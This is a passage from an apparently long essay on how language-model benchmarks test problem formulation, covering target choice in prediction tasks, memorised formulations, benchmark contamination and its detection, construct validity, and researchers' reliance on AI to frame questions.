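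The researchers had renamed the variables and altered some of the values to disguise the data. They searched the newer models' responses for the names of the sources and found matches in 26.3% of healthcare responses and 1.6% of employment responses. This is the opposite of what one would expect if recognising the data led to the right procedure.

This is weak evidence against their suspicion, because a language model can draw on a familiar literature without naming it. The healthcare data are also famous for a different lesson, that cost is a bad measure of need. In the original study, an algorithm used the cost of care to measure how ill patients were, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A model that recognised the data would be led to that lesson, not to the idea that enrolment changes cost.

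Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-6 Astra used the right procedure in only 3 of its 30 employment responses without a hint, while Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 used it every time. The settings also differ in their subject, their prompts and the share of people who received the intervention. Separating these causes would require problems that have the same structure but differ in how well known they are.

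### Does the prompt fix the target?

The low scores without a hint are failures only if the prompt contains enough information to determine the target. The task in the child-welfare prompt is to build "a predictive model for re_referred", the column that records repeat calls. The stated purpose of the predictions is to help identify children at high risk and inform future screening decisions. According to the list of variables, investigated families were referred for services.

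Staff will see the prediction before they decide whether to investigate, so a careful analyst could infer that a number that already includes the benefits of past investigations would be hard for them to use. But a response that predicts the recorded outcome has followed the prompt's literal instructions.

Instead of using risk without intervention, an agency might sensibly want to investigate the calls where investigating would do the most good. The table adds a third group to the earlier example and assumes that staff investigated half the calls in each group.

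| Group | Risk without investigation | Risk with investigation | Recorded average | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 25% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| C | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 5 points |

The recorded average ranks the groups C, B, A. Risk without investigation ranks them C, A, B, and the reduction in risk ranks them A, C, B. With 100 more investigations, the agency would prevent about 5 repeat calls in group C or about 30 in group A.

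Real programmes face the same choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a system for helping unemployed people in which predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the help benefited them. It also notes that there can be strong moral reasons to help those at greatest risk first. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that selecting people by expected benefit gave better results than selecting them by risk, unless policymakers cared very strongly about those at highest risk. But this analysis assumed fairly accurate estimates of benefit, which real datasets often contain too little information to produce.

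Zhang and Coston acknowledge that employment services can pursue either aim, and say they assume the goal is to help people with the lowest expected earnings. They also accept that cost is an imperfect measure of medical need. A response that estimated the benefit of training, or objected to predicting cost, could therefore be a good formulation and still fail the test.

For this reason, the score of 23% in child welfare probably understates how often the newer models gave a defensible answer. Also counting the 63 responses that explicitly warned about their target would raise the score to 97 of 150 (65%). The same change gives 92% for employment but only 19% for healthcare, so the healthcare score is low under either rule. But the more lenient rule gives credit for a warning even when it is attached to a prediction that staff shouldn't use.

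None of the seven prompts states the target plainly without also pointing to the problem in the data. A prompt could do this by saying that staff need to know how likely another call is if they don't investigate, and leaving out the sentences about protective effects and the screening column. A response that failed this version would have missed decision dependency, since the target would be clear. To test the choice of target as well, a grader could accept any of the three targets in the table if the response defended it, and give credit for asking the agency which one it wanted.

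## Keeping memorised formulations out of the test

Disguising a dataset, as Zhang and Coston did with their employment records, doesn't remove what language models have learned about how researchers usually analyse such data. Every test of formulation has this difficulty, because changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer useless but not a memorised formulation.

Suppose a telephone helpline has one adviser. Calls arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the adviser can handle μ an hour. Under the usual textbook assumptions, the average caller waits λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. If the adviser can handle 10 calls an hour, the wait is 24 minutes with 8 calls an hour and 54 minutes with 9. However often a tester changed the rates, a language model that remembered the formula would give the expected answer. But the formula assumes that nobody hangs up, which is unlikely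 when the average wait is 54 minutes. Similarly, the standard epidemic model assumes that people who recover stay immune, so it is the wrong model for a disease they can catch again.

### When recall counts as expertise

Knowing the standard formulations is a large part of being an expert. For example, loading a van is often a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A planner who recognises this and writes down the usual model has done the job well, and a test shouldn't penalise a language model for doing the same.

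Recall makes a score misleading if the model remembers the solution to the test problem itself, or if testers treat success on familiar types of problem as evidence that the model could formulate an unfamiliar type.

A small change to a problem can separate recall from careful reading. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and is choosing between a tent (6 kg, worth 10 points), a stove (4 kg, worth 6) and food (5 kg, worth 7). If t, s and f are 1 for items the hiker packs and 0 for the others, the standard model is:

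maximise 10t + 6s + 7f

subject to 6t + 4s + 5f ≤ 10

The best choice is the tent and the stove, worth 16. If packing the tent reduces the backpack's capacity by 2 kg, the limit becomes 6t + 4s + 5f ≤ 10 − 2t, and the best choice is the stove and the food, worth 13. A model that recalls the standard formulation and overlooks the extra condition will still answer 16, which is wrong only in the second version of the problem.

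### Newer problems, new names and new numbers

The most obvious protection is to use problems that appeared after the model's training data ends, which is why the dates of the modelling contests mattered. The main drawback is that somebody has to keep writing new ones. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that new problems soon end up in training data, and that replacing them makes it harder to compare models over time. New problems are also a weaker protection when testing formulation, because the formulation a new problem needs can already be in the training data. For example, a story about delivery robots may need the same equations as a decades-old one about lorries.

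Renaming the variables and altering the values takes much less work. The contest problems disguised as stories replaced the whole setting. But a drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six older models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. When the questions described things indirectly instead of naming them, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points. GPT-4o lost none, but it had an advantage because it wrote the indirect questions. Those questions may also be harder even for someone who has never seen the originals.

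Developers also train models on problems disguised in the same ways. In *StepORLM*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 50,000 optimisation problems, which a language model had written from templates and varied by rewording the text, converting units and scaling the numbers. A model trained this way may do well on disguised textbook problems even if it cannot formulate a problem that has no template.

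### Generating problems by program

A program can produce as many problems as a tester wants, with a verified answer for each. *OPT-Engine*, from January 2026, does this for ten standard types of optimisation problem. It generates the numbers for each problem, finds the best solution with a solver and inserts the numbers into a template. A language model then rewrites the description, and an automatic check compares the new version with the original.

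The tester can also control the size of each problem, such as the number of cities on a route. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on three types of problem, with and without a solver.

| Problem | No solver: easy, % | No solver: hard, % | With solver: easy, % | With solver: hard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | 58.3 | 2.0 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| Knapsack | 89.2 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 95.7 |
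| Shipping through a network | 10.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Without a solver, accuracy drops sharply as the problems grow. With one, it falls by about 12 points on the round trips and doesn't fall on the other two. Making these problems larger therefore mostly tests calculation, because the formulation for 20 cities follows the same pattern as the formulation for 5.

A language model that has a solver can still fail on larger problems. In *OR-LLM-Bench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Gao, Ge and colleagues generated a task on which GPT-5 nano's performance fell by more than 50% once the text exceeded about 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). They found that leading models could identify the general structure of a problem but had trouble matching large amounts of data to the right variables.

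The same researchers tested this explanation in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026). They kept the formulation fixed and increased the data from a few thousand tokens to between 23,000 and 35,000, using 50 problems of each type and size.

| Problem | GPT-5: small, % | GPT-5: large, % | GPT-5 nano: small, % | GPT-5 nano: large, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest transport | 100 | 90 | 100 | 32 |
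| Transport with cost and emissions goals | 70 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Staffing a service with queues | 80 | 66 | 56 | 0 |
| Average | 83 | 68 | 72 | 11 |

GPT-5 nano could clearly formulate the first type of problem, because it solved every small one. Small copying errors are enough to explain its lower accuracy on larger ones. A model that copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of copying 100 numbers without a mistake, but only a 37% chance with 1,000. In one case, GPT-5 reproduced a model with 12 variables and 13 constraints almost perfectly, but also put a coefficient from one constraint into another. This changed the best value from 581.41 to 580.06, so the answer was wrong.

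Gao and colleagues then moved the numbers into a data file that the model's program could read. On 150 problems of three types, GPT-5 nano's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 83.3% to 100%. Adding irrelevant text to restore the original length made no significant difference, so the improvement didn't come from the shorter text.

This is strong evidence that many failures on large problems are bookkeeping errors. But the testers had prepared the file, so the model could see from its labels which quantities the formulation needed. When GPT-5 nano had to extract the data into a file itself, it got 31% of 100 problems right, compared with 78% using the testers' file and 47% with the data in the prompt. Some of its mistakes were simple, such as reading 90% as 90 instead of 0.9. In other cases it left out quantities that the formulation required. Deciding which quantities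 matter is part of formulating a problem, so the testers' file supplied a little of the formulation as well as removing the copying.

Generated problem descriptions cost between $0.03 and $0.10 each, but a model could have an advantage on descriptions it wrote itself. Gao and colleagues had used GPT-5 to write theirs, so they tested for this by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a new set and comparing three models on both sets. Five of the six comparisons showed no significant difference. In the sixth, Claude Opus did 7 points worse on its own descriptions.

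A more serious weakness is that a generator repeats the same types of problem. *OptMATH* (Lu et al., 2025) built both a training set and a benchmark from the same generated material. Pairs of descriptions and formal models that passed its check became training data, and a filtered selection of the rejected pairs became the benchmark. A model trained on the training set has probably practised the types of problem in the benchmark, even if no individual problem appears in both.

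### Rewriting problems from research papers

Problems from research papers are far more varied than those a generator produces. Testers who use them should at least separate the papers used to develop a system from those used to test it, as *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026) did for a benchmark of 50 problems from papers and industry. But the underlying language model may have been trained on both sets of papers.

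*FrontierOR* (2026) took 180 tasks from papers published between 1992 and 2025. A language model rewrote each problem in everyday language, leaving out formulas, the paper's title and terms such as "decision variable". Fifteen PhD researchers then spent three weeks checking the material, and most tasks needed two or three rounds of repairs, so the process cost much more than a few cents per problem.

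The researchers also checked what the models had memorised by giving each one only the title of a paper and asking it to describe the problem and the algorithm. An AI judge with access to the paper looked for accurate details that would be hard to guess from the title. Claude Fable 5 gave such details for 103 papers (57.2%). The next highest count was 30, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had none.

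The benchmark has three main scores. The first is the share of large test cases for which the model's program found a workable plan. The second counts only plans at most 1% worse than the solver's, and the third also requires the program to be at least as fast as the solver.

| Model and tasks | Workable | Also good enough | Also fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, all 180 tasks | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
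| Claude Fable 5, without its 103 flagged tasks | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus, all 180 tasks | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the 74 tasks not flagged for any model | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Removing the papers that Fable 5 remembered lowered its scores by only 2 or 3 points, and even that loss may not be due to memory. As a rough check, Qwen3-Coder-Plus had shown no memory of any paper, yet it lost 4 points on each of the first two scores in its second row, which leaves out 106 tasks, including all 103 removed for Fable 5. The removed tasks were therefore probably a little easier than the rest, so it is unlikely that they were unusually hard and that memory had made up for the difficulty.

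This is fairly good evidence that remembering a paper's algorithm gave Fable 5 little advantage, but it doesn't show that the model worked out the formulations itself. The judge looked for details of the algorithm, while the formulation may be a standard one that appears in hundreds of other papers and textbooks. Removing tasks whose source paper the model knows can still leave tasks whose formulation it memorised from other sources. A model might also recognise a problem from its description but not from the title, or the reverse.

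*FrontierOR* also tests formulation less than its source material suggests, and mainly tests the design of efficient algorithms. Half its tasks have roughly 40,000 variables or more in their large versions, so even a correct formulation may be too slow to solve. *FrontierOR* tested five strong models on 50 tasks with the mathematical formulation added to the description. The average share of workable plans went from 0.49 to 0.46, and the share that were both workable and good enough went from 0.40 to 0.41. If formulation had been the main obstacle, both should have risen substantially. Fable 5 raised that second share from 0.50 to 0.60, but GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.37 to 0.29.

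### Changing the rules

A tester can change a problem so that the standard formulation is wrong, as in the hiker's second problem and the simulated worlds with altered physics. *OPT-Engine* directly compares this method with milder changes. Rewording the problems in more technical language and adding a fixed amount to the objective each did little harm to the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1. Adding one or two simple constraints consistently lowered accuracy in the three types of problem tested, with and without a solver.

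One of these constraints reduced the backpack's capacity by 2 kg if a certain item was taken. This has the same effect as making the item 2 kg heavier, so the problem was no harder to solve. The researchers take the drop in accuracy as evidence that models rely on textbook formulations.

Memory is one plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy. But accuracy also fell on the inventory problems, where the added constraints included a minimum stock level, a common textbook condition. The models may generally tend to overlook the last condition in a long description, whether or not it is familiar. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare an unfamiliar condition with a familiar one of the same length.

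Changing the rules also takes expert time, because someone has to write a new reference formulation for each change and check that the problem still makes sense. Very strange rules can reward models for ignoring useful knowledge, as in Zhang's test of Aristotle's physics.

### Keeping the problems private

Private problems can't leak from a public website, but outsiders can't check them for errors, which are common in the answer keys of optimisation benchmarks. Al-Lawati and colleagues also point out that companies are often unwilling to give a tester their model's weights, and that if the tester sends the questions to a company's servers instead, the company could keep them.

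They propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Let D be the original questions and φ(D) the published version. A dataset is *contamination-resistant* for a model M if M performs validly on φ(D) but training on φ(D) doesn't improve its general performance. The published version must have three properties:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering D from φ(D) is too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile.
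- **Equivalence:** M gives approximately the same output for φ(D) as for D.
- **Interoperability:** testers can convert φ(D) into a version that works for a different model.

A language model stores intermediate calculations as it reads a question, then uses them to write the answer. The proposal is to publish some of these calculations and withhold the question. A model can continue from them, but ordinary training requires the original words.

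Al-Lawati and colleagues propose this as an idea to develop and report no trial of a complete benchmark. Other researchers have recovered text from such stored calculations in some types of model. Converting the calculations for use in a different model may also introduce errors. The method suits single questions much better than tasks in which an agent gathers information over many steps.

Formulation tests have an additional problem, because the proposal leaves the expected answers in plain text. If the answer is a complete optimisation model, a developer could have a language model write a new story around it, as Huang and colleagues did for part of Mamo. Publishing only the best objective value would avoid this, but testers would lose the more detailed ways of checking a formulation. Keeping a question secret also doesn't help if its formulation is common in textbooks.

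### Why detection isn't enough

Contamination detection does not yet seem reliable enough for testers to publish their problems and discard the results of any model that trained on them. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Several methods worked at first, but after further training of a common kind, the signs of contamination faded while the inflated scores largely remained. When they contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, most methods did little better than guessing.

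Many detectors look for unusual confidence about the exact questions a model trained on. In these experiments, contaminated models were also more confident about similar questions they hadn't seen, which made seen and unseen questions hard to tell apart. This is a particular problem for formulation, because a model that has learned the knapsack formulation will be confident about every knapsack problem. A clean result from a detector is therefore very weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on the test questions.

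### A combination for a new test

None of these protections is sufficient alone, but their weaknesses differ enough that a new test could combine several:

1. **Start with unpublished problems from practitioners.** Specialists should record the goal and the conditions that mattered in the real case, including any that a newcomer would miss.
2. **Find the formulation a model would be likely to remember.** For each problem, the tester writes down the closest textbook model and checks whether it gives the right answer. If it does, the problem tests recognition of a standard formulation, and the tester should report it separately.
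3. **Write two versions of the other problems.** One version has an extra condition that is common in textbooks, and the other has a condition of similar length that makes the textbook model wrong. For the hiker, the first could be a limit on volume and the second the tent that reduces the backpack's capacity. The change can also concern the goal, as when a town wants to shorten the longest wait for an ambulance instead of the average.
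4. **Generate several small sets of data for each version.** The tester should confirm that the textbook model and the correct one give different answers. Putting the numbers in a file reduces copying errors, and including some irrelevant columns stops the file from giving away the formulation.
5. **Publish a few examples and keep the rest private.** Independent experts should still check the private problems, and the tester should replace any that have passed through a company's servers.

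The most informative result is the comparison between a language model's scores on the two versions. Suppose it solves 90% of the problems with a familiar extra condition. If it also solves 85% of the problems where the textbook formulation fails, recall of standard formulations can't explain most of its success. If it solves only 40% of them, the 90% score is a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

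## What the scores say about understanding

A test's scores can be hard to interpret even when it keeps out memorised answers, and researchers still disagree about which part of modelling is hardest for language models. On ContextMATH, which embeds contest problems in stories, Cao and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures to formulation. On problems from China's postgraduate modelling contest, Liu and colleagues found that models formulated problems well but carried out their plans badly.

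Two studies that used GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, also reached opposite conclusions. *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems* (Calais, Franco and colleagues, 2025) found that small models were two to seven times more accurate when the problems were converted into equations, which suggests that the text was the main obstacle. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the main obstacle was arithmetic. CoT, or chain of thought, means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

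### When arithmetic is the obstacle

Cheng and colleagues tested formulation and arithmetic separately by posing each problem in four ways. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and works for 50 minutes.

| Version | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How much does Weng earn? | 10 |
| Arithmetic only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Formulation with numbers | How much does Weng earn? | 12 × (50/60) |
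| Formulation with symbols | How much does Weng earn for y minutes at $x an hour? | x × (y/60) |

They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. When the models had to answer immediately, they made fewer mistakes in both versions of the formulation task than in the arithmetic. In the version with symbols, Llama 8B formulated 45.7% of the problems correctly and Qwen 32B formulated 76.8%.

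The researchers then let four of the models write out their reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 62.8 percentage points on the original problems and 58.7 on the arithmetic, but by only 17.6 on formulation with numbers and 6.7 on formulation with symbols. Cheng and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly helps models calculate, and that a low score without it may reflect poor arithmetic instead of poor reasoning.

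This is convincing for models that have to answer immediately, but people seldom use them that way now. Written reasoning raised Llama 8B's arithmetic score by 64.8 points, so it must have reached at least 64.8%, while the model's score for formulation with symbols reached only 56.7%. Formulation therefore became this model's weaker skill once it could write out its steps. This might explain why Calais and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, if their models could work step by step.

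However, the symbolic version probably understates what Llama can formulate. The model's score on the original problems also rose by 64.8 points, so it solved more of them than it could express in symbols. It can apparently set up a problem step by step without being able to write a single expression for the whole problem.

The ranking also reversed on SVAMP, a collection of one-step problems, where even the smallest models often did better at arithmetic than at formulation. Subtracting 3 from 5 is easier than working out that a story calls for subtraction, but an eight-step calculation is hard to do all at once.

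### Why the studies disagree

One possible explanation is that some problem descriptions give away more of the formulation than others. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, tested this with a type of problem that mathematics educators have long given to children. In one such problem, Steve has four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and the task is to find how many 1-metre planks he can saw from them. Multiplying gives 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, so the answer is 8.

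OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard problems, which don't require any thought about the real situation, in each of five attempts. On 39 classic problems, nearly all of which require such thought or have no sensible answer, only 79.5% of o3's responses and 80.0% of GPT-5's were acceptable. The arithmetic is simple in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

In a random sample of 100 GSM8K problems, 95 were of the standard kind, so it isn't surprising that Cheng and colleagues found formulation relatively easy for models. The models in the postgraduate contest were also helped by subtasks that contained much of the formulation, whereas the ContextMATH stories revealed less of it.

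The mix of problems can therefore determine which skill looks weaker. Suppose a model formulates 98% of problems correctly when the text states every relation, but only 60% when some are hidden. It miscalculates 20% of the time in both cases. If 90 of a test's 100 problems state every relation, the model will make about 6 formulation errors and 20 calculation errors. If 90 have hidden relations, it will make about 36 formulation errors and still 20 calculation errors.

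Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make a similar point about benchmarks in general. They treat a score as an average over questions of different difficulty:

S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)]

Here n is the number of questions, zᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and s(z) is the model's expected score at difficulty z. Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently if one has more hard questions. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined, the difficulties were far from evenly spread. Their main analysis gives each question one difficulty, but a test of formulation needs two, one for formulating the problem and one for solving it. With only one, a benchmark could appear to cover the whole range of difficulty even if every problem in it was easy to formulate.

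How researchers count errors matters at least as much. Qwen3-32B formulated about 29% of the AIME stories in ContextMATH incorrectly. It formulated about another 29% correctly but got the wrong answer. The two problems were equally common by this measure, which comes from separate runs for formulating and solving. The 80% figure leaves out stories whose original version the model couldn't solve, so formulation was bound to look more important.

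The difference between the two studies' results is more likely to come from what "solving" meant in each than from the choice of models. In ContextMATH it meant finding a number, while in the postgraduate contest it meant documenting a complete procedure. Model size can't explain both sets of results. Larger Qwen3 models were much better at solving in ContextMATH, where the smallest reached the right answer for only 13.5% of the stories it had formulated correctly, compared with 64.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the contest, larger Qwen models were better at identifying and formulating problems, but hardly any better at solving them, writing code or analysing results.

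These studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Whether formulation is the weakest step depends on the problem, the model and whether the model can write out its reasoning or use a calculator.

### What a failure could mean

Suppose a model answers that Steve can get ten planks. It may not know that sawing leaves offcuts he can't use, or it may know this but not apply it because the question looks like a multiplication exercise. The question may also be flawed, if Steve could reasonably glue the offcuts together.

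A hint can help separate these explanations if it doesn't supply the missing idea. The tester could add "Check that your answer would work in a real workshop." If the model changes its answer to 8, it probably had the idea already. If it succeeds only after the prompt states that offcuts can't be joined, it can use the idea but may not have thought of it. If it still answers 10 after that, it probably can't apply the idea.

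The tester should also try the general hint on a problem where multiplication gives the right answer. If Steve has four 2.5-litre containers of water, he can fill ten 1-litre bottles. A model that changes its answer to 8 here too may have inferred that the tester wanted a different number.

The newer models in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare test probably had the idea but didn't apply it, since nearly all their answers were right once they received a fairly revealing hint.

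People also fail to apply what they know. In a French study from 1980, children read that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and had to say how old the captain is. Of the first- and second-graders, 78% combined the numbers to get an age. They may well have known this made no sense but thought a math exercise required a number. Language models could have learned the same habit. o3 simply calculated an answer in 29% of its attempts at nonsensical problems. However, Strohmaier and colleagues had told every model that it was solving a mathematical word problem, which may have encouraged it to calculate.

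Several experts should answer the question without seeing the answer key, to check whether the test is at fault. If they disagree with one another or with the key, the model's failure is weak evidence about its understanding. Strohmaier and colleagues found that 9 of 100 randomly chosen SVAMP problems were nonsensical, so a model that sensibly declined to answer them could lose marks. Faulty questions and keys also explained many of GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures in physics.

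### What a success could mean

A model that answers 8 may have accounted for what happens when Steve saws a plank. But educators have used this problem since at least 1994, so the model may instead have learned the answer or a rule for problems of this kind. Changing the planks to 2.7 metres wouldn't expose a learned answer or rule, because rounding each plank's length down still gives 8. The tester needs to change the problem so that the learned rule gives a wrong answer.

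One possibility is to replace the wood with water. Another is to make each plank exactly 2 metres long and require every piece to be at least 1 metre. Each plank then yields only one piece that is long enough, because the saw turns a few millimetres of wood into dust.

| How the model got 8 | 2.5-litre containers, 1-litre bottles | Planks of exactly 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| It considers what happens to the material | 10 | 4 |
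| It always rounds down for each item | 8 | 8 |
| It rounds down only for planks | 10 | 8 |

Correct answers to both new problems would be fairly good evidence of understanding, especially if the model also solved problems about materials that educators hadn't written about. Another classic problem asks how many short ropes someone must tie together to stretch between two poles. Dividing the distance by the length of one rope gives too few because the knots use up rope. GPT-5 solved this problem once, and the other four models in the study never did. Success on the plank problem is therefore a poor predictor of success on the rope problem.

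Parallel problems provide weaker evidence. Strohmaier and colleagues gave o3 20 problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and 20 new problems with the same mathematics in different settings. The model solved all 40 every time, so it probably had not merely memorised the answers, but a memorised method would have worked for both versions.

A model can also get the correct answer from cues in the wording. If the problem says that Steve throws away the offcuts, the model doesn't have to think of them. The tester can remove such words and see whether the model still succeeds. In an earlier analysis that Strohmaier and colleagues describe, older AI models still correctly answered 60–80% of the problems in two collections after researchers deleted the question. The models must have relied on patterns in the rest of the text.

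Finally, the tester can ask when the model's formulation would stop working. A good response to the plank problem would mention joining the offcuts, or the width of the saw cut when no wood is left over. The tester should then pose one of those cases, because a model could repeat a standard warning without knowing how it affects the answer. Asking about these limits is particularly useful when a formulation predicts well for the wrong reason, as some did in the physics tests. A poor response is less informative than a good one, because models in Zhang's altered worlds often failed to notice errors in their own work.

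### Whether behaviour can establish understanding

One view is that a model that passed all these checks would understand the problem, because understanding a problem just means being able to formulate it reliably and flexibly. Teachers judge whether pupils understand division by whether they can apply it in new settings, notice when it doesn't apply and explain why. Anyone who denied that a model with the same abilities understood division would have to say what it lacked.

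Understanding can't be the feeling of having understood, since people often have that feeling and then get the problem wrong. If understanding made no difference to performance, we couldn't tell which pupils or models had it. Treating it as reliable and flexible performance doesn't make benchmarks decisive, because a model would also have to perform that way on problems that no benchmark contains.

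The opposing view is that behaviour on tests can't establish understanding, because very different processes can produce the same answers. Zhang argues that accuracy cannot, even in principle, distinguish understanding physics from having seen similar problems. If one model scores 90% and another 91%, we learn that the second solved slightly more problems, but not what kind of thinking it can do that the first can't.

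Teachers similarly worry about pupils who pick out the numbers and look for keywords. But a pupil who solves twenty varied problems can't have memorised millions of others, so a short exam is good evidence about a person. It is weaker evidence about a language model, which may have trained on many similar problems and learned shortcuts that the tester wouldn't think to check for.

This objection is strong against a high score on a fixed set of familiar problems, but weaker against tests in which each suspected shortcut would lead to a different answer. Zhang's own solution, testing models in worlds with unfamiliar laws, still tests behaviour. The more defensible version of the objection is that good answers are evidence of understanding only to the extent that the tester has ruled out other ways of producing them.

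Looking inside a model can rule out some of these possibilities. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models translate words directly into solutions, without forming a picture of the situation or a mathematical model. Cheng and colleagues found evidence against part of this claim. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each updating numbers that represent the text. The researchers copied these numbers from one problem into the same layer while the model was working on another.

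In one experiment, the first problem required 5 + 3 and the second 11 − 7. Copying from layer 13 or 14 of Llama 8B made 18 a more likely answer to the second problem. Since 18 is 11 + 7, the copying had transferred the addition but not the numbers. Copying from layer 18 made the model answer 8, the result of the first problem. Llama apparently determined the operation before it calculated the result.

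The researchers also copied representations from problems that contained only symbols. Inserting a representation of x − y into a problem that required 5 + 3 changed the answer from 8 to 2. This worked even when the two problems had unrelated wording.

Llama seems to form a simple mathematical model that it can use with different numbers. But this evidence comes from problems with a single operation, and Llama solved only 16.5% of two-operation problems when it had to answer immediately. Choosing subtraction also requires much less understanding than knowing what happens when someone saws a plank.

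The first view seems more useful for judging formulation, because a planner needs to know whether a model will choose suitable equations in a new case. The second view explains why the planner can't learn this from a benchmark score alone.

### Applying the standards of construct validity

AI researchers have begun to borrow the standards psychologists use to measure abilities they can't observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

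The review makes eight recommendations. The table shows what each could mean for a test of formulation.

| Recommendation | Application to formulation |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State whether it includes choosing the goal and the assumptions |
| Measure only that ability | Leave calculation to a solver, and allow another attempt when code or formatting fails |
| Use representative problems | Sample real cases without selecting those that models fail |
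| Explain any reuse of old problems | Report scores on the original and adapted versions |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some problems private, and include cases where the textbook model is wrong |
| Use statistics | Report the uncertainty in every score |
| Analyse the errors | Separate wrong formulations from faulty keys, code and arithmetic |
| Justify the test's validity | Show that scores predict performance on real modelling work |

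ContextMATH follows the fourth recommendation well, because it compares each story with the original problem. Its problems are less representative. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME is a calculator-free exam, so its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic manageable. The stories keep these numbers, but the numbers in a firm's records are rarely so convenient. The small samples also make the scores imprecise. GPT-5 solved 24 of the 30 plain AIME 2025 stories, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90% for its success rate on similar stories.

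Bean and colleagues suggest letting a model answer GSM8K questions with an expression that software then evaluates, which is close to Cheng and colleagues' version of formulation with numbers. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but that its relation to logical reasoning needs more explanation. A similar gap separates translating business word problems from deciding what a business should optimise.

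Two formulation tests can agree even when one or both are invalid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests will rise together. For the same reason, when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract an underlying ability from many benchmarks, the result may measure little more than model size.

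Kearns proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model was fitted to a large set of public results. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an approach that ignored measurement error.

To apply this to formulation, researchers could give the same language models an optimisation test, a statistics test and a test of pure calculation. If formulation is a distinct and general skill, optimisation and statistics scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with calculation scores among models of similar size. Companies often don't publish the size of their strongest models, so researchers might have to compare models with similar general ability instead. If optimisation and statistics scores were unrelated, a model's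 success with delivery routes would be no reason to trust its choice of a statistical target.

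## Relying on AI to frame research questions

How far researchers can rely on AI to frame their questions depends on how good its suggestions are and how researchers respond to them.

Researchers seem to use AI mostly for tasks other than framing research questions. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried chatbots in research, mainly for writing code and editing prose. Only 20% used coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. In another study, of its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. AI companies may be similarly cautious. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgement, cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that found no evidence that any of four leading AI labs relied on agents to set research agendas.

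But "what" and "how" are hard to separate in data analysis. Someone who has chosen to study whether a farm advisory service works may see how to measure a farm's productivity as a technical detail, although the choice of measure can determine the answer.

### Analysts who followed a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial of such decisions. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, which estimates causes and effects from data, each used Claude Code to analyse a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service, and its board had to extend the service to all farms or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the trial.

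Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
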